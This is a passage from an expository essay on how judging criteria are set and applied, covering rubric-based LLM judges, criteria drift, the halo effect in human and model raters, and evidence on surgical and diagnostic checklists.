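The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that nobody can foresee everything that will matter. *CDRRM* gives an example in which a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a single plain paragraph, and the other is long and impressive, with headings and numbered lists, but breaks off mid-sentence. A model judge without a rubric picks the long one, calls it comprehensive and misses the cut-off ending.

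Few people would think to write "the answer must not stop mid-sentence" before seeing these answers, because it seems too obvious to mention and there are countless other obvious requirements. Anyone who compares the two answers can see that it matters.

*CDRRM* turns this kind of comparison into a method for producing rubrics:

1. The researchers take pairs of answers in which the better one is already marked. A large language model analyzes each answer on the dimensions that matter for the request, such as logic or safety. For each point it has to quote the relevant part of the request and the matching passage in the answer.
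2. The model compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why one answer was better.
3. A model judges the pair again with this rubric. If it does not choose the marked answer, the researchers throw the rubric away.
4. A smaller model learns from the remaining rubrics to write new ones. When it gets a new pair, it can see both answers but not which one is supposed to win.

In steps 2 and 3, the model by design starts with a verdict and looks for criteria that justify it, as the police chief evaluators did without noticing. This is defensible during training because the verdict comes from outside the model, and the smaller model then has to write rubrics for pairs without being given the verdict.

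The resulting rubrics made judgments more accurate. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the better answer 76.4% of the time, averaged over three collections of test pairs. With a rubric, it chose correctly 79.0% of the time when the rubric writer had learned from rubrics written in one step, without the detailed comparison, and 85.8% when the writer had learned from the contrastive ones. Most of the additional gain from the contrastive rubrics came from RM-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether judges are misled by an answer's length. Accuracy there rose from 75.0% to 86.1%.

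The experiment compared two ways of preparing the training rubrics, which differed in more than whether the writer had seen the answers. The improvement may therefore come from the careful analysis and the filtering, so the result does not prove that criteria should come after the answers.

A rubric can be short if its writer looks at the answers first. Someone who doesn't know which criteria will separate the answers has to include many that won't. In an existing collection of machine-written rubrics, most had at least seven criteria. Randomly deleting a few criteria from the training data and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

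The executive summary also shows the risk. For that pair, the system wrote one rule requiring a complete summary that did not break off mid-sentence, and a second banning headings and bullet points the user had not asked for. But the user had not asked for a plain paragraph either, and many executive summaries have headings. The second rule happens to describe the losing answer, so it is hard to tell whether it is a real standard or one the model made up to fit.

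If the plain paragraph had broken off and the answer with headings had been complete, the rule about finishing the sentence would still make sense. But a rule against headings would count against the better answer, and the model probably would not have written it. A developer could try this swap on real pairs of answers to find out which criteria don't depend on the answer they favor.

Writing a new rubric for every pair can also make it impossible to rank more than two answers. Suppose A beats B on a rubric about completeness, B beats C on one about accuracy, and C beats A on one about tone. Each verdict may be defensible, but no ranking is consistent with all three.

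### Whether model judges bend their criteria

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach with the human-written rubrics in RubricBench. Their annotators wrote criteria without seeing the answers, to prevent bias after the fact, and had to exclude any criterion that depended on a feature of a particular answer. Under that rule, an annotator could not have banned headings in response to the answer that used them. An annotator could have required a complete answer, but only by thinking of that requirement without seeing the answers.

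Zhang and colleagues also claim that model judges without explicit criteria often invent criticisms to justify a biased verdict. This is plausible, but their experiments compare judges with different rubrics and do not measure whether a judge changes its criteria to suit an answer it already prefers. *CDRRM* does not measure this either.

The police chief design would work well for testing model judges. A developer could give a judge two answers, one thorough and one concise, and vary an irrelevant detail, such as which answer is attributed to a famous company's model. The judge would then rate how important thoroughness and conciseness are for the request. If it rated thoroughness as more important whenever the thorough answer had the famous label, it would be adjusting its criteria to favor that label. In a second condition, the judge would rate the criteria before seeing either answer.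 The difference between the conditions would show how much it helps to commit to criteria first.

Developers do not have to wait for the result, because commitment is much easier to enforce on a model than on a person. A manager who has met the applicants cannot forget them. With the two-prompt procedure described earlier, the model writes its criteria before it sees the answers, so the answers cannot influence the criteria. Including the answers in the same prompt removes this protection, even if the developer tells the model to write its criteria before its verdict.

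RubricBench showed that self-generated rubrics often miss essential criteria. Committing to such a rubric in advance ensures that the judge will apply it, but does not supply the missing criteria.

### When standards and cases change

People who judge many cases can change their criteria along the way, even if the criteria were good to begin with. AI developers call this criteria drift. A teacher might start out strict about spelling and become more lenient after thirty essays, or notice a kind of mistake in the tenth essay that should have lost marks in the first nine.

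*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied this with people who rated ideas in two waves. The researchers fitted a model to the first wave of ratings, which captured people's criteria at that time, and tuned an idea-generating system to that model. They then had to find out whether people preferred the tuned system's ideas in the second wave or had just become more generous.

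To separate the two, the researchers had participants rate the same control ideas in both waves, so any change in those ratings had to come from the raters. If someone rated the control ideas 5 in the first wave and 6 in the second, the researchers would subtract one point from their second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. An apparent improvement from 5 to 6.5 would then shrink to half a point. The researchers also estimated the shift with a statistical model that covered all the participants, but the subtraction is easier to check.

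Drift can also happen when the judge does not change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for the process by which a fixed model judge gradually stops agreeing with the people whose standards it should apply. The cause may be new user behavior, a new company policy or a different mix of cases. Suppose a shop's rubric for customer-service answers rewards a quick offer of a refund. If the shop later restricts refunds, the model judge will still consistently reward offers that the shop no longer wants.

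*PromptOps* therefore treats the judge's prompt as something that needs regular maintenance. How often to recalibrate it is a compromise that depends on the model and the cost. Human panels have a further reason not to revise their criteria constantly, because members who can change them whenever a case seems to call for it can also do so whenever they dislike the result.

### Drafting on old cases, then freezing

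The arguments for fixing criteria early and for looking at cases first are compatible, as long as the criteria come from cases other than the ones being judged. Sun and colleagues' criteria bank, described earlier, works this way. Its criteria came from old pairs of answers, and the system selects which criteria to use before it looks at a new pair.

An employer or a small team can do the same with a few dozen cases:

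1. Draft the criteria from the job or the request, then read some past cases and add what the draft missed. Last year's applications are suitable, especially those of people whose later performance is known.
2. Try the draft on other past cases. Zhang and colleagues checked some of their safety and reasoning rubrics on answers that had played no part in writing them, to see whether the criteria still separated good answers from bad ones. A criterion that worked only on the cases that inspired it should go.
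3. Freeze the list, the scales and any weights, and record them where everyone involved can see them.
4. Judge the new cases, and mix in a few old ones that already have scores. If the old cases now score higher or lower than before, the judges have drifted.
5. Revise the criteria between rounds, using what the judges noticed during the last one.

Sometimes a new case reveals a gap in the criteria that is too serious to leave until the next round. If a model's answer stops mid-sentence, a judge should not have to give it full marks because nobody anticipated that. The safest response is to write the missing criterion in general terms, add it to the list and rescore every case in the round on it, including those the judges had already accepted. This takes more work than making an exception for one case, but it means that an evaluator who adds "must have formal education" because of one applicant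 must also apply it to the applicant they favor.

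## Scoring each criterion separately

A judge can commit to a good list of criteria and still base every score on a single impression. In the hiring example, a manager who found applicant A charming in the interview may also give A high marks for conscientiousness, with little evidence. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and evidence for it in human ratings goes back to 1920. A bad impression can have the same effect, so an applicant who arrives late and flustered can lose points on every criterion.

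The halo effect undermines the procedure, because four scores that repeat one impression contain no more information than one score. Because they look like four pieces of evidence, they can still make the manager more confident than a gut feeling would.

Separate scoring is meant to prevent this by having the judge look at the evidence for one criterion at a time and form an overall view only at the end.

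### Telling halo from real quality

The halo effect is hard to detect because good qualities often go together. Someone who organizes an essay well usually writes decent sentences too, so a judge who gives high marks for both may be right.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how experts and crowd workers scored summaries on coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. It measures how closely the scores on two criteria agree, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For crowd workers, agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across all pairs of criteria. For experts, it was 0.52 between coherence and relevance and 0.43 between consistency and fluency, but slightly below zero for the other four pairs. The experts apparently saw two distinct qualities where the crowd workers saw one. On average, two model judges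 separated the criteria about as much as the experts did, but they grouped the criteria differently.

Sunkavalli (2026) tested for halo more formally in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on the five official criteria of the ENEM, a national school exam. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Without halo, a judge who scored an essay's grammar higher than predicted would be no more likely to score its argument higher than predicted. But the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across criteria, at 0.26 on average and at 0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges.

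It is unclear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different essays for the two groups, suggested that models had at least as much. But models showed less when they and trained raters scored the same two sets of English essays. On the first set, the typical model had a halo of 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the typical model had 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The measure is also unstable. When Sunkavalli analyzed the same human raters without the models, their halo was between 0.00 and 0.26.

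### A structured interview, question by question

Structured interviews are the best-known attempt to score each criterion separately. To hire the middle manager who will mostly settle disputes between departments, the interviewer could ask every applicant to describe a time they had to resolve a disagreement between two colleagues or teams. The scoring sheet includes descriptions, called anchors, of what an answer looks like at several points on the scale.

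| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Took a side without hearing the other, or left the dispute to someone else |
| 3 | Heard both sides and reached a settlement, but does not know whether it lasted |
| 5 | Found out what each side needed, got both to agree, and checked later that the agreement held |

The interviewer scores each answer before asking the next question, and each question has its own scoring anchors. Nobody discusses the applicant as a whole until all the scores are written down.

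Each rule removes one way the halo effect can bias scores. Asking everyone the same questions keeps the interviewer from giving a favorite easier ones. The anchors tie the score to what the applicant said. Scoring each answer immediately means a joke in the last five minutes cannot raise the score for the first answer. If panel members score on their own before they talk, one member's enthusiasm cannot influence the others' scores.

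The protection is incomplete, because an interviewer who heard a brilliant first answer may still score the second more generously. To reduce this influence further, an employer could assign each question to a different interviewer, or record the interviews and have someone score every applicant's first answer before scoring any of the second answers.

An unstructured interview follows no set plan and leaves the interviewer with an impression. This can be worse than having no interview. Meijer and colleagues warn that when people judge holistically, these impressions can dilute better information from grades or tests and make the final judgment less accurate.

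Figures for how well any interview predicts job performance depend heavily on a statistical correction. Employers only see the later performance of people they hired, and most of those people did well in the interview. Their interview scores are therefore closer together than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation with performance. The usual formula for correcting this is

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

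where r is the correlation among the people hired and r′ is the estimate for all applicants. The ratio u is the standard deviation of the interview scores among all applicants divided by that among the people hired. If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, the corrected validity is 0.36. If u is really only 1.1, it is 0.27. An analyst who assumes too large a u will therefore overestimate validity, and a later revision will lower the estimate even though the interviews have not changed.

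### Leaving intuition until last

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed an army interview in which interviewers scored each criterion separately and then gave an intuitive rating. The procedure for company boards described earlier builds on that interview. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony call the procedure the Mediating Assessments Protocol because the separate assessments come between the evidence and the final decision.

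Success in interviews would support the protocol only by analogy. An army interviews many recruits and can check later which ratings predicted good soldiers. But a board that buys a company every few years has few outcomes to learn from, and each deal needs a different list of aspects. To test the protocol directly, researchers could give comparable groups the same past deals, with known results, and have only some of the groups use it.

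Another option is to turn the overall impression into one more score. Meijer and colleagues do this with the applicants from the hiring example. Applicant B won on the plain sum, 13.5 to 13. Adding the manager's overall ratings, 3.5 for A and 2 for B, puts A ahead, 16.5 to 15.5. If the manager's overall rating mostly reflects A's good interview, the interview counts twice. Meijer and colleagues report that adding such a rating generally neither improves nor harms accuracy unless it has a high weight, and that it gives decision makers a greater sense of control.

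### Three procedures for model judges

Like commitment, separate scoring is easier to enforce on a model than on a person, because a developer can send each question as a new call, a request that includes nothing from earlier ones. Developers use three main procedures.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a free software framework of the same name that makes a separate model call for each criterion. Each call contains the work and a single criterion. The model returns a verdict with a short explanation, or replies that it cannot assess the criterion. Scoring ten criteria with three model judges takes 30 calls.

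A model can score the whole rubric in one call, reading the work once and returning a verdict on every criterion. This takes less compute than a separate call for each criterion, but the model writes later verdicts with its earlier ones in context, so a run of passes could make another pass more likely.

**Separate notes on each answer.** This procedure compares two answers by assessing each answer separately, rather than each criterion. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) call their version PREPAIR in *The Comparative Trap*. The model writes a short assessment of answer A without seeing B, and one of B without seeing A. In a final call, the model gets both answers and both assessments and chooses the better answer.

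Suppose a user asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer is a friendly full sentence that gives 2x + 5, which is wrong. The other is just "4x + 5", which is right. The friendly answer looks more helpful when the two are side by side, but a model that assesses it alone is more likely to check the mathematics.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. They also ran a control in which the model wrote the same kind of notes while seeing both answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer.

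| Judge | Direct comparison | Notes with both answers in view | Separate notes (PREPAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

PREPAIR's average gain is about 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 24.48% is the average relative improvement. Only about three of the 11 points came from writing notes, so most of the benefit came from considering each answer separately. GPT-4o gained almost nothing, and all six models tested are now old.

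PREPAIR offered little benefit on ordinary pairs, in which neither answer is designed to mislead the judge. Across four models and 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench, a standard collection of chatbot answers, its accuracy ranged from three points below that of direct comparison to just under one point above. Judges that scored each answer alone and never compared them did much worse, at 52 to 62% compared with 61 to 69% for direct comparison, which suggests that seeing both answers helps on such pairs.

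### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Different judges agree more when they give a verdict on each criterion, even in a single call, than when they give one overall mark. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had three model judges rank 16 models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position. When they gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of about 13 criteria, they agreed on the positions of 14.

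After the researchers removed about a third of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed, all three judges agreed on all 16 positions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose which criteria to remove using the same judges' verdicts on the same models. The experiment also measured only consistency, not validity.

Splitting the rubric further, into one call per criterion, seems to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score the five ENEM criteria in separate calls, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli had not planned this test in advance. About half the halo remained, perhaps because every call still contains the whole essay, so elegant prose could still raise a model's score on any criterion.

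A smaller halo effect does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the most direct test of accuracy in September 2026 (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). Three fast, inexpensive models judged about 5,000 pairings of a piece of work with a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The work came from nine collections with human judgments, including chemistry answers, health advice, dialogues and essays by learners of English.

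| Judge | Accuracy gain from using the whole rubric | Same, without the learner essays | Cost, one call per criterion | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Overall, the procedure made almost no difference. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine collections), 13 favored the whole rubric, 11 favored separate calls and three were exact ties. Only two differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Both were on the learner essays and favored the whole rubric by about six points.

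Those six points may have little to do with halo. The models marked the learner essays far too harshly, and Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones. With the whole rubric in view, that gap shrank to 1.05 levels, so Luna may have improved simply by becoming more lenient. The improvement was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 13% to 31% on syntax but falling from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

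Switching between the procedures changed 12 to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while repeating the same whole-rubric request changed 7 to 14%. The additional changes were about as likely to be wrong as right. Since the two sets of runs were eight days apart, an unannounced model update could also have contributed.

An experiment at Microsoft also suggests that when criteria are clear enough, how the judge goes through them hardly matters. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a model judge security reports using six hand-written checks, presented as a yes-or-no list, a single paragraph or six separate scores. In all three formats, the judge passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one.

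Accuracy alone gives little reason to pay more for one call per criterion, but separate calls are still useful for finding out which criteria cause trouble. The September runs used almost five times as many calls but cost at most 1.8 times as much overall, because much of the models' output covers the individual criteria either way.

### Checks, scales and anchors

How well a model scores a criterion also depends on the kind of answer the criterion requires. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge them on six criteria. Some conversations combined strengths and weaknesses, such as a natural style and a factual error, to show whether the judge was relying on one general impression.

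| Type of criterion | What the judge scored | Exact agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Factual accuracy | 87% |
| Unordered categories | Length of the response | 81% |
| Ordered scale | Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity | 38 to 58% |

The researchers warn against ranking the types of criteria on this evidence, which includes only one yes-or-no criterion and one with categories. The results therefore don't show that developers should turn everything into yes-or-no checks. An ordered scale also gives the judge more ways to be wrong, and the judge was within one level of the reference 85 to 93% of the time. Despite the 81% for length, the judge recognized only 14% of the responses that were too long.

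Agreement between judges also varies among yes-or-no criteria. In a second test, two model judges applied 931 such criteria to research reports written by AI systems. They disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

Judges also disagree about what the numbers on an ordered scale mean. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models grade the security reports on a general scale from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. On the six yes-or-no checks, each model passed at least 95.8%.

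Written anchors may not be enough to solve this for models. The ENEM graders all had the same official rubric, and their scores correlated with human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). Yet on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. On the English essays, trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it.

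Real examples helped somewhat. Sunkavalli compared each model's scores with human scores on 100 essays and subtracted the average difference from the model's later scores. This reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which adjusting the whole scale can't fix.

### How splitting hides an omission

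Dividing up a judgment makes it easier to spot errors in the material being judged. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that model judges detected errors in research agents' work more accurately when they examined it in pieces than when they judged a whole report at once. But examining the pieces may not reveal omissions, because the missing material isn't in any of them.

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues therefore warn against splitting where completeness matters, and say that holistic judges with detailed rubrics do better there. Their evidence is an experiment in Xinran Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). Every judge in that experiment made a single call, and some split the answer into individual claims, so it did not compare a separate call for each criterion with one call for the whole rubric.

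One case concerns the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The reference answer covers when Congress passed it and when the states ratified it, but the answer to be judged mentions only ratification, on December 6, 1865. A judge that splits the answer into claims finds one, confirms it against the reference and may conclude that the reference fully supports the answer. It never checks for the date of passage. A judge that splits the reference into claims has two to look for and finds that one is missing.

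Zhang tested this on 400 answers to ambiguous questions from the ASQA collection. Of these, 200 were exact copies of the reference, and 200 contained only half of the required answers. A judge that labeled every answer complete would therefore be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Splits the answer | Splits nothing, uses a rubric | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
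| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored barely above 50% when they split the answer, because GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers and Gemini only 12.5%. In a smaller test with Claude models, telling the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap. The survey's warning holds for splitting the answer, but splitting the reference beat the undivided rubric by an even wider margin.

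The best method depends on what the verdict should measure. On questions with popular misconceptions as wrong answers, splitting the answer worked at least as well as the rubric, because the mistake was in the answer's text. Splitting the reference can also be too strict. When Zhang personally labeled 60 of the cases, nine of the "incomplete" answers seemed acceptable, including the one about the 13th Amendment. By those labels, splitting the reference was the worst of the three methods for every judge.

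Splitting a rubric into separate calls can hide omissions in a similar way. If separate calls score accuracy, tone and formatting, a report that leaves out the main finding can pass all three. A judge asked for an overall verdict could notice the omission, but may still miss it. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a free-form verdict on the security reports, Sonnet passed every report with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83% and Opus 75%.

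A criterion about completeness worked. One version of the rubric asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system, and with that check the judge caught every omission that the rubric's author had not anticipated. A model later reviewed the rubric and deleted the check as too vague, after which the judge caught between 8% and 25% of these omissions.

An open check like this works only if the judge can tell what is missing. The judge of the security reports had a full inventory of the system, and Zhang's judges had a reference answer. A judge of something like the earlier walking tour for elderly visitors usually has neither, so it must notice on its own that rest stops are missing.

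## Checklists in surgery and diagnosis

Surgical teams also have trouble noticing when a step has been missed. If nobody gives the patient an antibiotic before the operation, nothing looks wrong at the time. A checklist makes someone ask whether it was given.

People use checklists both to catch forgotten steps like this one and to improve judgments, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a patient who is short of breath. A team that confirms the antibiotic has done what the item requires, but a doctor can go through a list of possible diseases and still pick the wrong one. Evidence that checklists catch forgotten steps is therefore weak evidence that they improve judgments.

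### Eight hospitals, before and after

The best-known surgical checklist comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are simple facts, such as whether the sponge count is complete. A few require more thought, such as when the surgeon tells the team how much blood loss to expect.

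Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including a large public hospital in Manila and a rural one in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients from the months before its introduction with 3,955 from the months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 30 days | 1.5% | 0.8% |
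| Any major complication, including death | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Infection of the surgical site | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Received antibiotics appropriately | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

At one hospital that used a checklist, the share of patients who got their antibiotics appropriately rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist worked as it should, by helping staff use antibiotics they already knew about and had in stock.

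The results at another hospital are harder to explain. Complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, even though the share of patients who received all six steps stayed at about 94%. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

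The design cannot settle this, because no group of hospitals went without the checklist over the same period. The checklist was also not the only change. Before introducing it, local leaders learned where their hospital was falling short, and they then trained the staff.

People may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on having an observer in the operating room. But staff can know they are in a study without anyone watching them, so this finding only partly rules out that explanation.

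### Ontario makes it routine

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. This gave hospitals that had not volunteered for a research project a reason to adopt a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

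Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the small drop in deaths was real and due to the checklist, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out an improvement anywhere near as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate almost halved.

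One possible reason is that Ontario's patients had less to gain because few were likely to die, but this cannot be the whole explanation. About 61% of the operations in Ontario were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, whereas only a tenth of the patients in the eight hospitals went home the same day. However, the death rate among Ontario's inpatients was 1.71% before the checklist was introduced, higher than the average in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58% afterward.

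Another possible explanation is that teams did not really use the list. After the first few months, hospitals publicly reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but they were assessing their own compliance, and a completed form does not show whether the surgeon stopped to listen. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, thought such figures unlikely.

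Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell only among patients whose teams had completed it, but completing it may not be the reason. Patients whose teams skipped it were more likely to die than patients had been before the hospital introduced it, which an unused checklist cannot have caused. Teams may have skipped it when a patient was in immediate danger, in which case the patients with completed checklists were at lower risk to begin with.

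The third possibility is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so its design was no stronger in that respect. But it covered nearly every hospital in the province, so researchers could not publish only the successes. Six of the hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

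### A randomized trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a trial with a better design. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started without the checklist and adopted it one after another, three to four weeks apart, in random order. At any point during the rollout, some specialties had the checklist and others did not, which helps separate its effect from a general improvement over time.

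Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% across all operations, and to 11.5% where teams used all three parts of the checklist. Patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence here that the checklist prevents complications, but it has weaknesses. Orthopedic operations made up a third of the total before the checklist and more than half of the operations with a completed list. Heart and chest operations carried about eight times the odds of a complication, so the mix of patients strongly affects the results. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and several other differences, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. However, this analysis left out the 820 operations in which teams used the list partly or not at all. It also treated thousands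 of operations as independent, although the researchers had randomized only five specialties.

Calculated from the published percentages, the complication rate in those 820 operations was about 15%, still well below the original 19.9%. Partial use of the checklist may have helped, or part of the decline may have had another cause.

Later reviews have not resolved the matter. *Safety of surgery* assessed the existing meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and found that they agree that complications and deaths fell with checklist use. But it rated confidence in their results as critically low. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a review of 25 studies, several of which found that deaths fell but complications did not. If the checklist saves lives by preventing complications, both should fall. The same review found benefits mainly in poorly resourced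 hospitals.

*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies, and only 38% of them describe how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the checklist is more clearly linked to better communication and safety culture than to patients' health.

The checklist probably prevents some complications when teams have been missing important steps and use the list to catch them. Deaths halved in the first study, but that result is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect if it requires the checklist.

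### Giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses

In diagnosis, the closest equivalent to forgetting a step is failing to consider a disease. A differential diagnosis checklist is meant to prevent this by listing conditions that could explain a particular symptom.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a differential diagnosis checklist on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a short video, chose from 30 diagnostic tests, interpreted the results and gave a diagnosis.

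The researchers randomly assigned students to work without help, to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, or to do the same with a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list left out the correct diagnosis for half of the cases, and the researchers had warned the students that this could happen.

| | Correct diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Correct final diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
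|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Not asked | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Told to write down possibilities | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Printed list with the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Printed list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

A list that included the correct diagnosis helped a great deal. The main difference was that more students thought of that diagnosis in the first place, much as the business students described earlier recognized criteria that they had failed to list. The list did not make students more thorough, since every group ordered 22 to 24 tests on average. It also doesn't seem to have made them much better at choosing between diagnoses. The share who wrote down the correct diagnosis exceeded the share who settled on it by 14 points with the complete list, and by 16 points among students who had to write down possibilities without a printed list.

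Other case-specific lists contain findings to check instead of diseases to consider. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, earlier experiments found that clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made. This worked for interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and for diagnosing common heart valve diseases by physical examination.

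Several other tests found no benefit:

- In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, 31 pediatricians read ten ECGs each, looking for signs of a risk of sudden death. The 17 whom chance had assigned a checklist were not significantly better at detecting them.
- *Diagnostic Errors* reports no significant difference between trainee oral surgeons with and without differential diagnosis checklists, although those without one tended to make more errors.
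- In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, 14 people read X-rays with the help of AI, then looked again with a checklist. Three of them changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and nobody's score improved.

These studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the X-ray study had no control group. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every relevant checklist will help. A reminder to check one part of an ECG is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether that part is abnormal.

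### Reminders to slow down

A general checklist removes the need to write a new one for every symptom. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes one called TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. It prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, look for alternatives, check that they have enough evidence, and consider what else might be influencing them.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for such reminders is weak. In the Berlin experiment, students who only had to write down and rank the possibilities were right 53% of the time, compared with 49% for those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kämmer and colleagues add that earlier research had not shown that general checklists substantially reduce errors. But they cite a study suggesting that doctors who critically review their own reasoning may make fewer errors in difficult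 cases.

The likely reason is that a reminder to consider alternatives does not supply any. A student who has forgotten that a heart rhythm can cause breathlessness may still not think of it after reflecting. The students who had to write down their own ideas produced fewer than four per case, about as many as doctors had considered in earlier studies without a reminder. General and case-specific rubrics for model judges differ in a similar way, as the results on health questions discussed earlier showed.

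A more demanding reminder might work better, as it did when the business students had to find a set number of additional criteria. Kämmer and colleagues suggest testing a similar approach in diagnosis by asking doctors to consider a specific number of alternatives or to start considering them early.

So far, tools that support doctors' reasoning seem to improve accuracy only slightly on average, according to a review of 26 studies by Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. This average can hide large differences between tools. In Berlin, even the same printed list raised accuracy by 26 points when it named the patient's disease but didn't help otherwise.

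### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

No list can include every disease, so some patients will have a disease that isn't on it. In Berlin, students with an incomplete list were right 43% of the time, six percentage points less than students without help. Adjusting for case difficulty reduced the gap to three points, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to nine points better. The experiment was too small to show whether omissions make diagnoses less accurate.

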